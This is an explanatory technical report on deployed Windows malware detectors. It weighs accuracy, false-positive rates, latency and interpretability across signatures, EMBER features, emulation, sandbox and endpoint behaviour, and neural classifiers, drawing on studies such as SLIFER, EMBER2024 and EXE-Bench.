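# Accuracy, computing cost and interpretability in deployed malware detection

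## What a malware detector on a computer has to do, and the limits it works under

Malware is software designed to do harm, for example by stealing passwords or by encrypting a company's files and demanding a ransom. A malware detector, commonly called antivirus, is a program that tries to distinguish malware from ordinary software, preferably before the malware runs. Windows includes one, Microsoft Defender. Vendors also run detectors in their own data centres, where no user is waiting for the result. On an endpoint, meaning a user's own computer, phone or server, the detector has to share the processor and memory with the user's other programs.

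Early detectors worked mainly from signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts copied from malware they had already seen. Products still use signatures, but a list of known patterns always lags behind new malware. Most antivirus vendors face 2 million or more new malicious files a month, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021). So vendors add classifiers, which are statistical models trained on large collections of malicious and harmless files. A classifier gives each new file a score, and the detector treats the file as malware if the score passes a chosen threshold.

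### From download to verdict

When a user downloads an installer, the detector first checks it before the user clicks on it. Microsoft Defender scans files as programs open and close them, according to text/plain's *Understanding Defender AV Scans* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on the product, so it scans the installer about when the browser finishes saving it. Defender scans all downloads and attachments unless someone turns this off, according to a Defender security guide on STIG Viewer (2026), a site that lists security settings for administrators. Trend Micro, another vendor, scans a file each time the user receives, opens, downloads, copies or modifies it, and grants access only if the scan finds nothing.

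According to text/plain, if the installer arrives in a zip archive, Defender doesn't scan it until the user extracts it, because unpacking can take a long time and may need a password. The delay reduces protection on that computer only slightly, since the program must be extracted before it can run there.

Antivirus products access files through a filter driver, code that runs inside Windows between programs and the disk. When a program asks to open a file, Windows passes the request to the filter first, and the antivirus can make the program wait while it scans. Al-Saleh and Hamdan (2019), in *Precise Performance Characterization of Antivirus on the File System Operations*, measured how much this delays each type of file operation. They wrote their own filter driver, placed it above the antivirus's driver, and timed every request on the way down and on the way back up. They tested five Windows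 7 machines, each with a different antivirus product, and a sixth with none. Most of the added time came from opening files. Writing and closing times hardly changed, and reading got faster, presumably because the scan had already loaded the file into memory.

Windows 7 is long out of date, but Microsoft Defender still works the same way. Microsoft describes its normal behaviour as "Open now, scan now" and offers one exception, a special storage volume for software developers where Defender scans a file only after it has opened. Microsoft says this is faster but gives less protection.

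A scan of a Windows installer usually examines a PE (Portable Executable) file, the standard format for Windows programs and libraries. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 Windows malware detectors, describes the format's layout. Headers contain the information Windows needs to load the program. A section table gives the position of each section, and the sections hold the compiled code, images and other resources, and starting data. Windows ignores any extra bytes at the end of the file when it loads the program.

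Static analysis judges the file from these contents without running it. Most classifiers cannot take a PE file as input, so the detector first converts it into a fixed list of numbers, a step called feature extraction. One widely used feature set, EMBER, covers header fields, section properties, imported system functions, and statistics on the file's bytes and text strings. The trained model then computes a score from those numbers, which is called inference. Some neural networks skip feature extraction and take the raw bytes as input.

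On the user's computer, Microsoft Defender runs lightweight models that classify a file within milliseconds. If the file still looks suspicious, Defender can stop it from running and send it to Microsoft's servers, where larger models classify it within seconds. Other vendors also run checks that need little computing before those that need more.

If every static check lets the installer through and the user double-clicks it, the detector can then use dynamic analysis, which judges a program by what it does when it runs. The program may run in an emulator (software that imitates a computer), in a sandbox (a dedicated, isolated machine), or on the endpoint itself. Microsoft says Defender watches the endpoint for events such as a process making unusual changes to existing files or adding an entry to the list of programs that start with Windows.

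A behavioural detector on an endpoint judges a program while it runs on a real machine, and its evidence is poorer than laboratory results suggest. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that the detector has to use behaviour on that machine because a sandbox run would keep the user waiting too long. They tested three published designs that catch about 95% of malware in sandbox recordings while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. On recordings from real users' computers, models trained on sandbox data caught about 17% at best. Training on real users' recordings raised that to about 49%. The recordings date from 2018 and include only programs that a commercial product's earlier checks had failed to settle, so the figures describe the hard cases left for a behavioural detector, not malware in general.

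Background scans run separately. A quick scan covers the places where malware commonly hides, while a full scan checks every file, which Microsoft says can take from several hours to several days. Defender aims to keep average processor load under 50% during scheduled scans, but this is not a hard cap. Microsoft says scheduled full scans are generally unnecessary, and text/plain calls nearly all manual scans redundant, since Defender already checks each file on access.

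If any of these checks flags the installer, Defender by default acts without asking the user. It may delete the file or quarantine it, which Microsoft says keeps the file from doing harm while still letting the user restore it. By default, Defender deletes quarantined files after 90 days. A mistaken verdict is therefore often reversible, but somebody has to notice the mistake and restore the file.

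### How much slowness and how many false alarms people put up with

Latency is the time from the start of a check to its verdict. It includes feature extraction, so a model's inference time alone can understate the latency of a detector that spends most of its time preparing the file. Memory use includes the space the model occupies and the working space each scan needs. Latency and memory use matter more on an endpoint than in a laboratory. Ponte and colleagues note that ordinary laptops are unlikely to have the graphics processors on which researchers run large neural networks, and that a laptop cannot use all its resources to check a few downloads. They add that some accurate models take seconds or even minutes per prediction, which is too slow for an endpoint.

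In *Malware Bytes*, an article in the US government journal *The Next Wave*, James Holt and Edward Raff (2024) write that antivirus began as a product for home users, who would abandon it if it made their applications slow to load. Holt and Raff, who spent a decade building malware detectors at a US government research laboratory, call this limit a "friction ceiling". It applies to false alarms as well as to speed. Each time the detector flags a harmless program, it interrupts someone's work, and someone has to investigate and then add the program to a list of exceptions. Users who go through this often enough stop using the product.

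The account is based on experience and gives no figures for how many seconds or false alarms are acceptable. It explains why vendors design for few false alarms even if that means missing some malware. It also shows that the right balance depends on the job. In a forensic investigation, where people already suspect malware, a miss is the more serious error and false alarms are manageable. Some government missions need a risk judgement on every file. For those, Holt and Raff want a score that ranks files from most to least suspicious, because a yes-or-no answer cannot rank them.

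Their own early deployments had a hard time limit, because a detector that took longer than 100 milliseconds could not keep up with the incoming data. The simple detector that met this limit used a list of six-byte patterns, each with a weight that pushed the score towards malicious or harmless. Model and code together took a few megabytes, and the program could read a file through a small buffer, adding up the weights as it read. It processed a file faster than the file could reach its destination, so it added almost no delay.

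### Why a small false positive rate still means many false alarms

A detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious files that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are malicious files.

An organisation's computers might receive 10,000 new files a day, 10 of them malicious, and its detector might catch 9 of those 10. The false positive rate applies to the 9,990 harmless files.

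| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Malicious files caught | Share of alarms that are false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 9 | 92% | 98.99% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9 | 53% | 99.89% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 9 | 10% | 99.98% |
| No detector at all | 0 | 0 | none raised | 99.90% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, staff would look into about 109 alarms a day to find 9 real ones. The last column shows why accuracy, the share of all files that the detector judges correctly, is a poor guide here. Calling every file harmless gives an accuracy of 99.90%, which is higher than that of a detector that catches nine tenths of the malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

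The table holds the catch rate fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more malware through. The share of alarms that are false also depends on the mix of files. Nguyen and colleagues cite a ratio of about 80 harmless files to each malicious one on networks, a much larger share of malware than in the example. At that ratio, with the same 90% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate, 47% of the alarms would be false.

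Statisticians call the neglect of such proportions the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the idea to computer security and argued that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. The mistake has persisted, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns against reporting accuracy alone. It shows that even the standard plot of true against false positive rates can look excellent while most alarms are wrong, and recommends also looking at precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

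*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) found no consensus on how low the false positive rate needs to be. Most research that took the issue seriously reached between 1% and 0.1%. A test of commercial products recorded fewer than 20 false positives in over a million files, which is below 0.002%, though the exact make-up of the test files is not public. Nguyen and colleagues put the requirement for products in use at 0.1% at most, and preferably 0.001% or less, so a research result of 1% is at least ten times too high by their standard.

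Rates this small are also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.001%, a test set of 100,000 harmless files should produce one false alarm, so one more would double the estimate and one fewer would reduce it to zero. Engineers have to set the threshold before the detector runs on new files. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had either chosen it afterwards, using the same test files on which they reported results, or had not said how they chose it. When Nguyen and colleagues corrected for this, some of the reported catch rates turned out to be off by 35% or more in relative terms.

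### Three things that people call interpretability

When a detector gives no reason for its verdict, the verdict is hard to check, and hard to dispute if it is wrong. But "interpretability" refers to several different things, and a detector can provide one without the others.

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its own rules or weights. Holt and Raff's list of weighted byte patterns meets this definition because anyone can see which patterns raised a file's score and by how much, although a reader may not understand what six bytes of machine code mean.

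A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the model has scored the file. The usual kind is feature attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the score. It can be used on models far too large for a person to read, but it can describe the model wrongly. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model actually used.

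A report of evidence describes the file, not the model that classified it. For example, capa, a tool from the security company Mandiant, identifies a program's capabilities. Such a report can be completely accurate without explaining why the classifier gave the file a high score.

Ordinary users need little explanation of a detection. Microsoft's *Protection History in the Windows Security App* describes what Defender shows them. Each detection gets a card, coloured red or yellow if it needs attention, which records what Defender did and offers choices such as removing, restoring or allowing the file. A user deciding whether to allow a file could use one plain sentence of evidence about it, but a list of feature weights would not help.

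Once security analysts have found malware on an important machine, Holt and Raff write, they want to know how it got there, what it is for, how it works, who made it and how its owner controls it. Answering these questions can take days or weeks for one file. The questions are about the program, so a report of evidence helps analysts most. Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting*, make a related distinction between low-level explanations, which name characteristics of the file, and high-level ones, which name the malicious activity. They add that analysts also want to know which features led to a prediction, so that they can adjust the detector to catch similar malware.

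The vendor's engineers need to know what the model used to reach its verdicts. Holt and Raff's first detector did well in the laboratory, but in its first field trial it labelled everything as malware, and the customer gave up on it. All their harmless training files had come from a clean installation of Windows, so the model had learned to separate Microsoft's files from all others by the company's copyright notice. A report on the contents of the flagged files would not have exposed this shortcut, but a readable model or a faithful post-hoc explanation could have. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend explanation techniques for finding such shortcuts, while granting that the techniques have limitations.

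Auditors, who check a detector on behalf of customers or regulators, need much the same thing in a form they can verify. Saqib and colleagues argue that the reasons for calling software malicious have to be clear and justifiable, and that transparency lets outsiders look for bias and error. For an auditor, an unfaithful explanation may be worse than none, because the auditor would be approving reasoning that the detector never used.

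All of this uses the same processor time and memory. A larger model may catch more malware but takes longer to run, and computing an explanation uses time that could have gone to another check. The evidence so far does not settle whether a better detector must be slower or a readable one less accurate. Holt and Raff's detector was small, fast and readable, and less accurate than commercial products, but those products also had far more data, years of analysts' labour and the ability to observe how programs behave. Arp and colleagues observe that simple models are easier to explain, need less computation and are often effective in practice, so speed and readability may go together. How much accuracy does extra computation add in each part of a detector, and how much accuracy must be given up, or computation added, to get a trustworthy explanation?

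## Extracting evidence from a file: what each kind costs and adds

A detector often spends longer collecting evidence about a file than scoring it. Collection takes from less than a hundredth of a second to minutes, depending on the kind of evidence, so a detector that has to classify a file before the user notices a delay can collect only some of it.

### How long each kind takes

In *SLIFER*, Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) built a detector of the same name from public components and timed each one on a powerful workstation. In *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning*, Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues timed the extraction of several sets of features, all from the same files, on a computer with a laptop processor.

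| Evidence | SLIFER tests, mean time for malicious / harmless files | Bettaieb and colleagues, median time | Share of files on which it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte patterns | 0.029 s / 0.065 s | | 0% |
| Raw bytes, read by a neural network | 0.009 s / 0.007 s | | 0% |
| EMBER features | 0.15 s / 0.22 s | 0.027 s | 0% to 5.4% |
| Graphs from disassembled code | | 0.224 s | 1% to 9% |
| Emulation | 2.4 s / 3.0 s | | 39% to 45% |
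| Sandbox run | | 3 to 5 minutes (not a median) | 3% to 18% |

The SLIFER times include scoring. MalConv, a neural network that reads the first megabyte of a file as raw bytes, is the fastest entry because it needs no feature extraction. The classifier that uses EMBER features took 17 to 34 times as long, which Ponte and colleagues attribute to feature extraction. The model itself is small. It consists of gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the earlier ones. The tree model trained in *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), the paper that introduced the features, had fewer than 10,000 adjustable values, compared with about a million in MalConv. A faster tree model would therefore hardly reduce the total time. MalConv's lead would probably shrink on an ordinary laptop, because the workstation had two graphics processors, which suit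 neural networks.

The two studies' times for extracting EMBER features differ by a factor of five or more. Hardware can't be the main reason, because the slower time comes from the better computer. Much of the gap probably comes from file size and the choice of average. A quarter of the files that Bettaieb and colleagues processed took more than 0.128 seconds, nearly five times the median. In the SLIFER tests, the times varied so much that a few slow files must have raised the mean. Bettaieb and colleagues also used only 32-bit programs and left scoring out of their times.

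Other published figures cover different parts of the work. Anderson and Roth needed 20 hours on a 2015 laptop to turn stored features into the final numbers, or about 0.07 seconds a file if that covers all 1.1 million files. Those 20 hours exclude reading and parsing the files, yet they exceed the three hours needed to train the model. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later detector from the SLIFER group took about 0.26 seconds a file for EMBER features and 8.1 seconds for emulation.

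Programming language may also affect extraction time. The published EMBER code is in Python, while some newer scanners use compiled languages such as Rust, but these studies didn't time the same extraction in both kinds of language.

### Hashes, byte patterns and imports

The simplest check computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and looks it up in lists of known malicious and harmless files. It fails on every file missing from the lists, and a malware author can get a new hash by altering one byte. Demetrio's lecture slides, *Pick Two*, cite a Microsoft figure that 96% of threats appear only once.

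Byte patterns can match many variants of the same program. YARA, a widely used open-source tool, searches a file for text or byte sequences and applies a rule such as "report the file if pattern A or pattern B is present". Anyone who can read the rule can see why it matched. The search takes longer on large files. Harmless programs are usually bigger than malware, so searching them took more than twice as long in the SLIFER tests.

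The 2,700 public rules in SLIFER caught only 15% of the malware in one test collection and 34% in another. They also flagged 0.5% to 0.9% of harmless files, far too many for a product. A vendor's own rules should catch more malware and flag fewer harmless files. Some of the public rules apply only to files below a certain size, so an attacker could evade these by adding useless bytes to the end of a program.

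The next step up is to parse the file, following the PE format to find each part. The import table is especially useful because it lists the Windows functions that the program expects to call, which hint at what it can do. The scanner described in *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) checks the markers that identify a PE file, finds the import table and records the functions that the program takes from each library, in order. Some entries give only a number instead of a name. The scanner looks these up in tables covering about 300 functions and labels any it can't find "unknown". It keeps at most 512 functions, and its model then scores the list in under a millisecond.

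Packing hides much of this evidence. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs. The packed file's import table may list little more than the functions this routine needs. Makers of harmless software use packers too, so a detector can't simply flag every packed file.

A model that relies on a few header fields can also make many errors. Adobe released a free classifier that used only seven, and it flagged 53% of the harmless programs in Anderson and Roth's test files as malware. Its harmless training files came largely from Windows itself, so it may have learned to recognise Microsoft's software, much as Holt and Raff's first detector did. But its training data was also old by the time of the test, and Anderson and Roth did not separate the two explanations.

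### The EMBER features

EMBER combines many measurements that each take little computation. The original version sorts them into eight groups, which together produce 2,351 numbers for each file. Entropy, which appears in three of the groups, measures how random the bytes look and is high in compressed or encrypted data.

| Group | What it records | Needs parsing? |
|---|---|---|
| General information | File size, number of imports and exports, presence of a signature or debugging data | Yes |
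| Header | Timestamp, target machine, version numbers | Yes |
| Imported functions | Libraries and functions that the program calls | Yes |
| Exported functions | Functions that the file offers to other programs | Yes |
| Sections | Name, size, entropy and properties of each section | Yes |
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 byte values occurs | No |
| Byte-entropy histogram | How often each byte value occurs in stretches of low or high entropy | No |
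| Strings | Number, length and entropy of text strings, counts of file paths, web addresses and registry keys | No |

With these features, Anderson and Roth's trees caught about 93% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Anderson and Roth call the test relatively easy because more than 40 antivirus products had already flagged every malicious file in it.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updated both the features and the files. It describes each file with 2,568 numbers. The new features cover the file's digital signature, traces left by the tools that built the program, and matches for 76 text patterns that may reveal its behaviour. A tree model caught 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1% on a mix of Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files.

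Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first, but that at least five flagged in a new scan a month or more later. The score they used, which combines precision with the share of malware caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test files to 0.572 on these evasive ones. Some of that fall occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the evasive one. But malware was rarer still in a test on families missing from the training data, and the score there was 0.899, so the evasive files are also harder to detect.

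Extraction can also fail because a file is malformed. Windows may still run a file that the parser can't read, so the detector has to classify it anyway. EMBER extraction failed on 5.4% of the files in one SLIFER collection and on fewer than 0.1% in the other. Treating every failure in the first collection as malware would have raised the catch rate from 91% to 92% and the false positive rate from 0.4% to 12%, because most of the unreadable files were harmless. Ponte and colleagues therefore recommend passing such files to the next check, and letting them through if no check can read them.

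In Joyce and colleagues' version, the extractor records 88 kinds of parsing errors and warnings as features, because malware often parses badly, especially after packing. If parsing fails completely, the extractor can still compute the byte histograms, the string features and a few general measurements.

### How feature hashing saves space and loses names

Function names are hard to feed to a model that expects a fixed list of numbers, because there are so many of them and new programs bring new ones. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, found 28,667 different imported functions in their files. They represented each function as a yes-or-no feature and kept the 3,732 that appeared in at least 1% of files. A person can read the resulting list, but it leaves out the rarer functions.

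EMBER uses feature hashing instead. A fixed formula turns each name into a slot number, and the extractor marks that slot. The extractor has no dictionary to store or search, and the list never grows. A toy version has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. Its formula divides the number of letters in the name by eight and keeps the remainder.

| Function | Letters | Slot |
|---|---|---|
| ReadFile | 8 | 0 |
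| GetVersion | 10 | 2 |
| WriteProcessMemory | 18 | 2 |

A program that imports ReadFile and GetVersion becomes the list 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. So does a program that imports ReadFile and WriteProcessMemory. GetVersion only returns the Windows version, but WriteProcessMemory can change another program's memory, which some malware does to hide its code there. The model cannot use this list to distinguish the two programs. If slot 2 raises the score, a feature attribution can identify only slot 2.

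EMBER's formula mixes the letters far more thoroughly and assigns functions to 1,024 slots, but names still collide. If it were applied to all 28,667 functions that Dambra and colleagues found, each slot would hold about 28 on average. Models trained on EMBER perform well, so the collisions seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, presumably because the other features usually separate the programs.

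The loss of interpretability is harder to repair. Demetrio notes that nobody can reconstruct the original file from the finished list of numbers. An analyst who still has the file can run its imports through the formula again to see which landed in slot 2, and may find only one or two names. But the model's treatment of slot 2 depends on every function that shared it in training, so the function in this file may not be the one that made the slot look suspicious. Here a shorter input does reduce interpretability. Dambra and colleagues avoided that loss by using a longer list, but they dropped the rare names.

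### Disassembly, emulation and sandbox runs

Disassembly turns a program's machine code back into readable instructions. Bettaieb and colleagues used IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler, to build graphs showing which functions call each other and how control moves within each function. Building the graphs took about eight times as long as extracting EMBER features, and they gave up on any file that took more than 900 seconds. On new files from the same sources as the training files, accuracy was 98.7% with the graphs and 99.7% with EMBER features.

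Packing widened the accuracy gap between EMBER features and graphs. Bettaieb and colleagues packed the test files that they could with UPX, a common packer. Accuracy, weighted equally between malicious and harmless files, was 94.7% with EMBER features and 52.8% with the graphs. The graph model did little better than guessing because it classified nearly every packed program as malware. It did far better against an attack that alters malware to escape detection. The altered malware evaded detection by the EMBER model on at least 98% of files and by the graph model on at most 1.4%. But the attack targeted the EMBER model, so this doesn't show that graphs are safer in general.

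SLIFER used Speakeasy, an open-source emulator that records the functions a program calls, and passed its reports to a neural network called Nebula. Emulation takes less computing than running a full copy of Windows, but it failed on 39% of the files in one collection and 45% in the other. When Ponte and colleagues counted those failures as harmless, this stage on its own caught 23% of the malware in the first collection and 41% in the second. Even when emulation succeeded, some malware got a different score on a second run because it had called functions that return the current time or an identification number.

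Bettaieb and colleagues let each program run for two minutes in Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox, and the whole process took three to five minutes. Turning Cuckoo's report into features then took a median of 0.031 seconds. Many programs never ran properly. Some were incompatible with the system or lacked a component they needed, and others may have detected the virtual machine and stopped. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes.

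### Whether costlier evidence catches more malware

Behaviour should be better evidence than static features. According to *Trident* (2026), attackers can easily change a file's static features by packing or encrypting it, but find it much harder to change what the program does and still achieve their aim.

Dambra and colleagues tested whether this advantage shows up in practice. They collected 67,000 malicious programs, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless ones from a moderated software repository. They ran every program in a sandbox, then trained models on about 30,000 static features, on about 90,000 dynamic features, and on both together. Static features did better than dynamic ones, and combining the two was only marginally better than using static features alone. Gaps in the recorded behaviour reduced accuracy considerably. Known tools had been used to pack or protect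 22% of the malware, which should hurt static features most, but packing showed no correlation with accuracy.

Bettaieb and colleagues later found much the same with different features. On files from the same sources as the training data, accuracy was 99.7% with static EMBER features and 99.5% with sandbox features. On files from new sources, accuracy fell to 76.4% and 70.5% respectively, and the two models caught 54% and 41% of the malware. Accuracy depended far more on the source of the files than on the kind of evidence. The comparison somewhat favours static features, because it included only files on which every extraction had worked. When they added the files that had failed in the sandbox, the static scores dropped sharply, probably because those files included two malware families missing from the training data.

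SLIFER ran emulation last, after checks that need less computation. Emulation raised the catch rate from 88% to 89% in one collection and left it at 94% in the other, while false alarms rose in both. It helped more with keyloggers, which record what people type, raising their catch rate from 43% to 52%.

These results may understate the value of behavioural evidence. Kaya and colleagues point out that at least 20 antivirus products already recognised 93% of the malware in Dambra and colleagues' study, and that its harmless programs came from a trusted source. Static features should do well on such files, which leaves little room for behaviour to help. According to *Trident*, some earlier behavioural models also ignored uncommon sequences of function calls and cut long reports short, so a better model might get more evidence from the same recording.

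### Behaviour on real users' computers

A detector on an endpoint can record what a program does while the user works with it, such as the files it creates, the processes it starts and the changes it makes to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. This method has no single extraction time to compare with the others, because recording continues for as long as the program runs. Its main drawback is that malware may do harm before the detector has recorded enough to identify it.

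Kaya and colleagues tested this kind of evidence with about a million recordings that an antivirus vendor had made on customers' computers in more than 100 countries. The recordings covered 900 malicious programs and about 25,000 harmless ones. They also gathered reports on about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes, and reduced the recordings and reports to the same types of action. They trained the models on programs that first appeared before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

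Models trained on sandbox recordings catch about 95% of malware in the sandbox but only about 17% in recordings from users' computers, partly because the malware in those recordings is harder to detect. When Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to the mix on users' computers, the catch rate dropped from 93% to 63%, even though the programs still ran in the sandbox.

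Most of the remaining fall seems to come from differences between sandboxes and users' computers. In one sandbox, a file name connected with the Sogou web browser appeared in the recordings of 9% of the training programs, all of them malicious. On users' computers the same name was rare and appeared only with harmless programs. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such accidental clues, probably left by software installed on the sandboxes. The models also learned that a very short recording suggests malware, because malware often stops early when it detects a sandbox, but this clue is useless on a real computer.

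Harmless programs change their behaviour too. On users' computers, the launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloaded a long list of game files or started a game. In one sandbox it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. The training data for a model built from that sandbox's recordings would contain no examples of the launcher's normal behaviour.

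To reduce these problems, Kaya and colleagues adjusted the training data to resemble the data found on endpoints, and trained the models to treat different recordings of one program alike. At a false positive rate of 1%, the catch rates rose from 17% to 22% for models trained in a sandbox and from 49% to 52% for models trained on users' recordings. Even these figures are somewhat generous. That false positive rate is too high for a product, and Kaya and colleagues chose their best models on the test data because they had so few malicious programs. But the vendor's less computationally demanding checks had left all of these programs undecided, so catching half of the malware among them is still a real gain.

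## The classifier: what a larger model adds and what it costs to run

The classifier turns the detector's evidence into a score. Boosted trees do this with a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. A typical byte-level network needs billions of multiplications, and the largest byte models of 2026 need hundreds of trillions. The extra arithmetic has so far added very little accuracy to the basic decision between malicious and harmless.

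### Scoring a file with boosted trees

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the features. The first test might check whether any section of the file has an entropy above 7. Each answer determines the next test, and the last answer leads to a leaf, which holds a number. A positive number moves the score towards malicious, and a negative number moves it towards harmless.

In a toy model with three trees of two tests each, a file might reach leaves worth +1.1, +0.4 and −0.3, which total 1.2. The formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts this total to a score between 0 and 1, here 0.77. The detector then compares the score with its threshold.

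The number of tests is the number of trees times their depth, so the toy model needs 6. A model with 100 trees, each five tests deep, needs 500, and one with 1,000 trees, each ten tests deep, needs 10,000. An ordinary processor can finish either in well under a millisecond, so adding trees barely increases the latency. File size makes no difference at this stage, because the list of features always has the same length.

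### Scoring a file from its raw bytes

Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, introduced MalConv, the network that most later work on raw bytes uses for comparison. It scores a file in four steps:

1. It replaces each byte with eight numbers learned in training. The byte's own value would be misleading, because a byte of 65 isn't necessarily closer in meaning to 66 than to 200.
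2. It divides the bytes into windows of 500 (512 in later versions) and applies 128 filters to each window. A filter is a list of weights. The network multiplies each number in the window by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum is high if the window contains the pattern that the filter learned. A second set of 128 filters computes how much of each result to keep.
3. For each filter, it keeps only the highest result from anywhere in the file. This suits PE files, whose contents can appear in almost any order.
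4. A small final layer combines these 128 numbers into a score.

Networks that apply filters along their input in this way are called convolutional. The number of multiplications is the number of windows × the width of a window × the numbers per byte × the number of filters. MalConv's windows don't overlap, so each byte passes through each filter once and the formula simplifies to bytes × 8 × 256. The total grows in proportion to the length of the input, reaching about 4.1 billion multiplications at MalConv's limit of two million bytes.

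A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, uses attention instead. Standard attention compares every item in the input with every other item, so the number of comparisons is the square of the input length. The table assumes that each byte is one item.

| Bytes read | Tests in 100 trees of depth five | Multiplications in MalConv's filters | Pairs compared in one layer of standard attention |
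|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 0.1 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 500,000 | 500 | 1 billion | 250 billion |
| 2,000,000 | 500 | 4.1 billion | 4,000 billion |

Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, tried several kinds of attention on whole programs and estimated that each would take at least a century to make a single pass through the training files.

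### Why a small model can be slow

A model's size can mean its parameter count, which is the number of values that training adjusts, or its file size, which is that count times the space each value takes up. MalConv has 1,067,529 parameters, which occupy about 4.3 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. Storing each in one byte would reduce the file to about 1.1 megabytes without changing the count.

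Latency depends on how often the network uses each parameter. NGramConv, another convolutional network, has only 17,957 parameters and reads about a quarter as many bytes as MalConv, yet it takes about four times as long per file. Its filters are narrow, and if they move along the file in small steps, the network has to apply them hundreds of thousands of times. ResNet18, originally designed for images, has more than 600 times as many parameters as NGramConv but is faster.

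Working memory includes the network's intermediate results, which can take up far more space than the model. In *Beyond Raw Bytes*, Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) calculated that when training a 12-layer network on inputs of 65,536 items, the parameters and the data needed to update them would take up 1.27 gigabytes, and the intermediate results 270 gigabytes. Scoring a file needs much less memory than training, because the computer can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them.

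Even a large difference in inference time may not matter to the user. Brahimi and colleagues tested several networks on lists of imported functions. Their transformer took 1.39 milliseconds per file, about 2.5 times as long as their convolutional network, and was no more accurate. But reading and parsing the file took about 50 milliseconds, so switching to the convolutional network would reduce the total time by less than 2%.

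### EXE-Bench

Published comparisons of classifiers usually differ in their training files, test files and hardware. Ponte and colleagues released EXE-Bench in July 2026 to remove these differences. It compares 30 detectors, all trained on the same set of about 600,000 Windows programs from 2017 or earlier. One uses boosted trees with EMBER features. Five are neural networks that read bytes, and the other 24 are variants of four of those networks, designed to offer a guarantee against small changes to the file.

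Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Accuracy** is the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware caught, on test files from the same collection. Where a detector has an adjustable threshold, Ponte and colleagues set it to flag 1% of harmless files.
- **Later data** is the F1 score on programs dated from January 2019 to April 2022. It is an average over ten four-month periods, weighted by the number of files in each.
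- **Robustness** is the share of malware that the detector still catches after attackers alter the files, averaged over alterations of increasing size.
- **Speed** is I = e^−t, where t is the average time per file in seconds, including any feature extraction. Ponte and colleagues timed 1,000 files of roughly average size on a 24-core desktop processor, without using its graphics card.

A speed score I can be converted back to seconds with t = −ln I. A score of 0.87 means about 0.14 seconds, 0.98 means about 0.02 seconds, and 0.05 means about 3 seconds. The published scores have only two decimals, so each stands for a range of times, and for the fastest detectors that range is wide relative to the time itself. A score of 0.99 could mean anything from 0.005 to 0.015 seconds, a factor of three, while the time for a score of 0.87 is uncertain by only about 4% either way.

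| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy | Later data | Robustness | Speed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.134 to 0.145 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| NGramConv | First 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.078 to 0.089 |
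| ResNet18 | File as a 256 × 256 image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.046 to 0.057 |
| AvastConv | First 500 KB | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.015 to 0.025 |

The boosted trees are the most accurate, perform best on later data and are the most robust. They are slower than all five of these networks, and BBDnn and MalConv are roughly five to ten times as fast as the trees.

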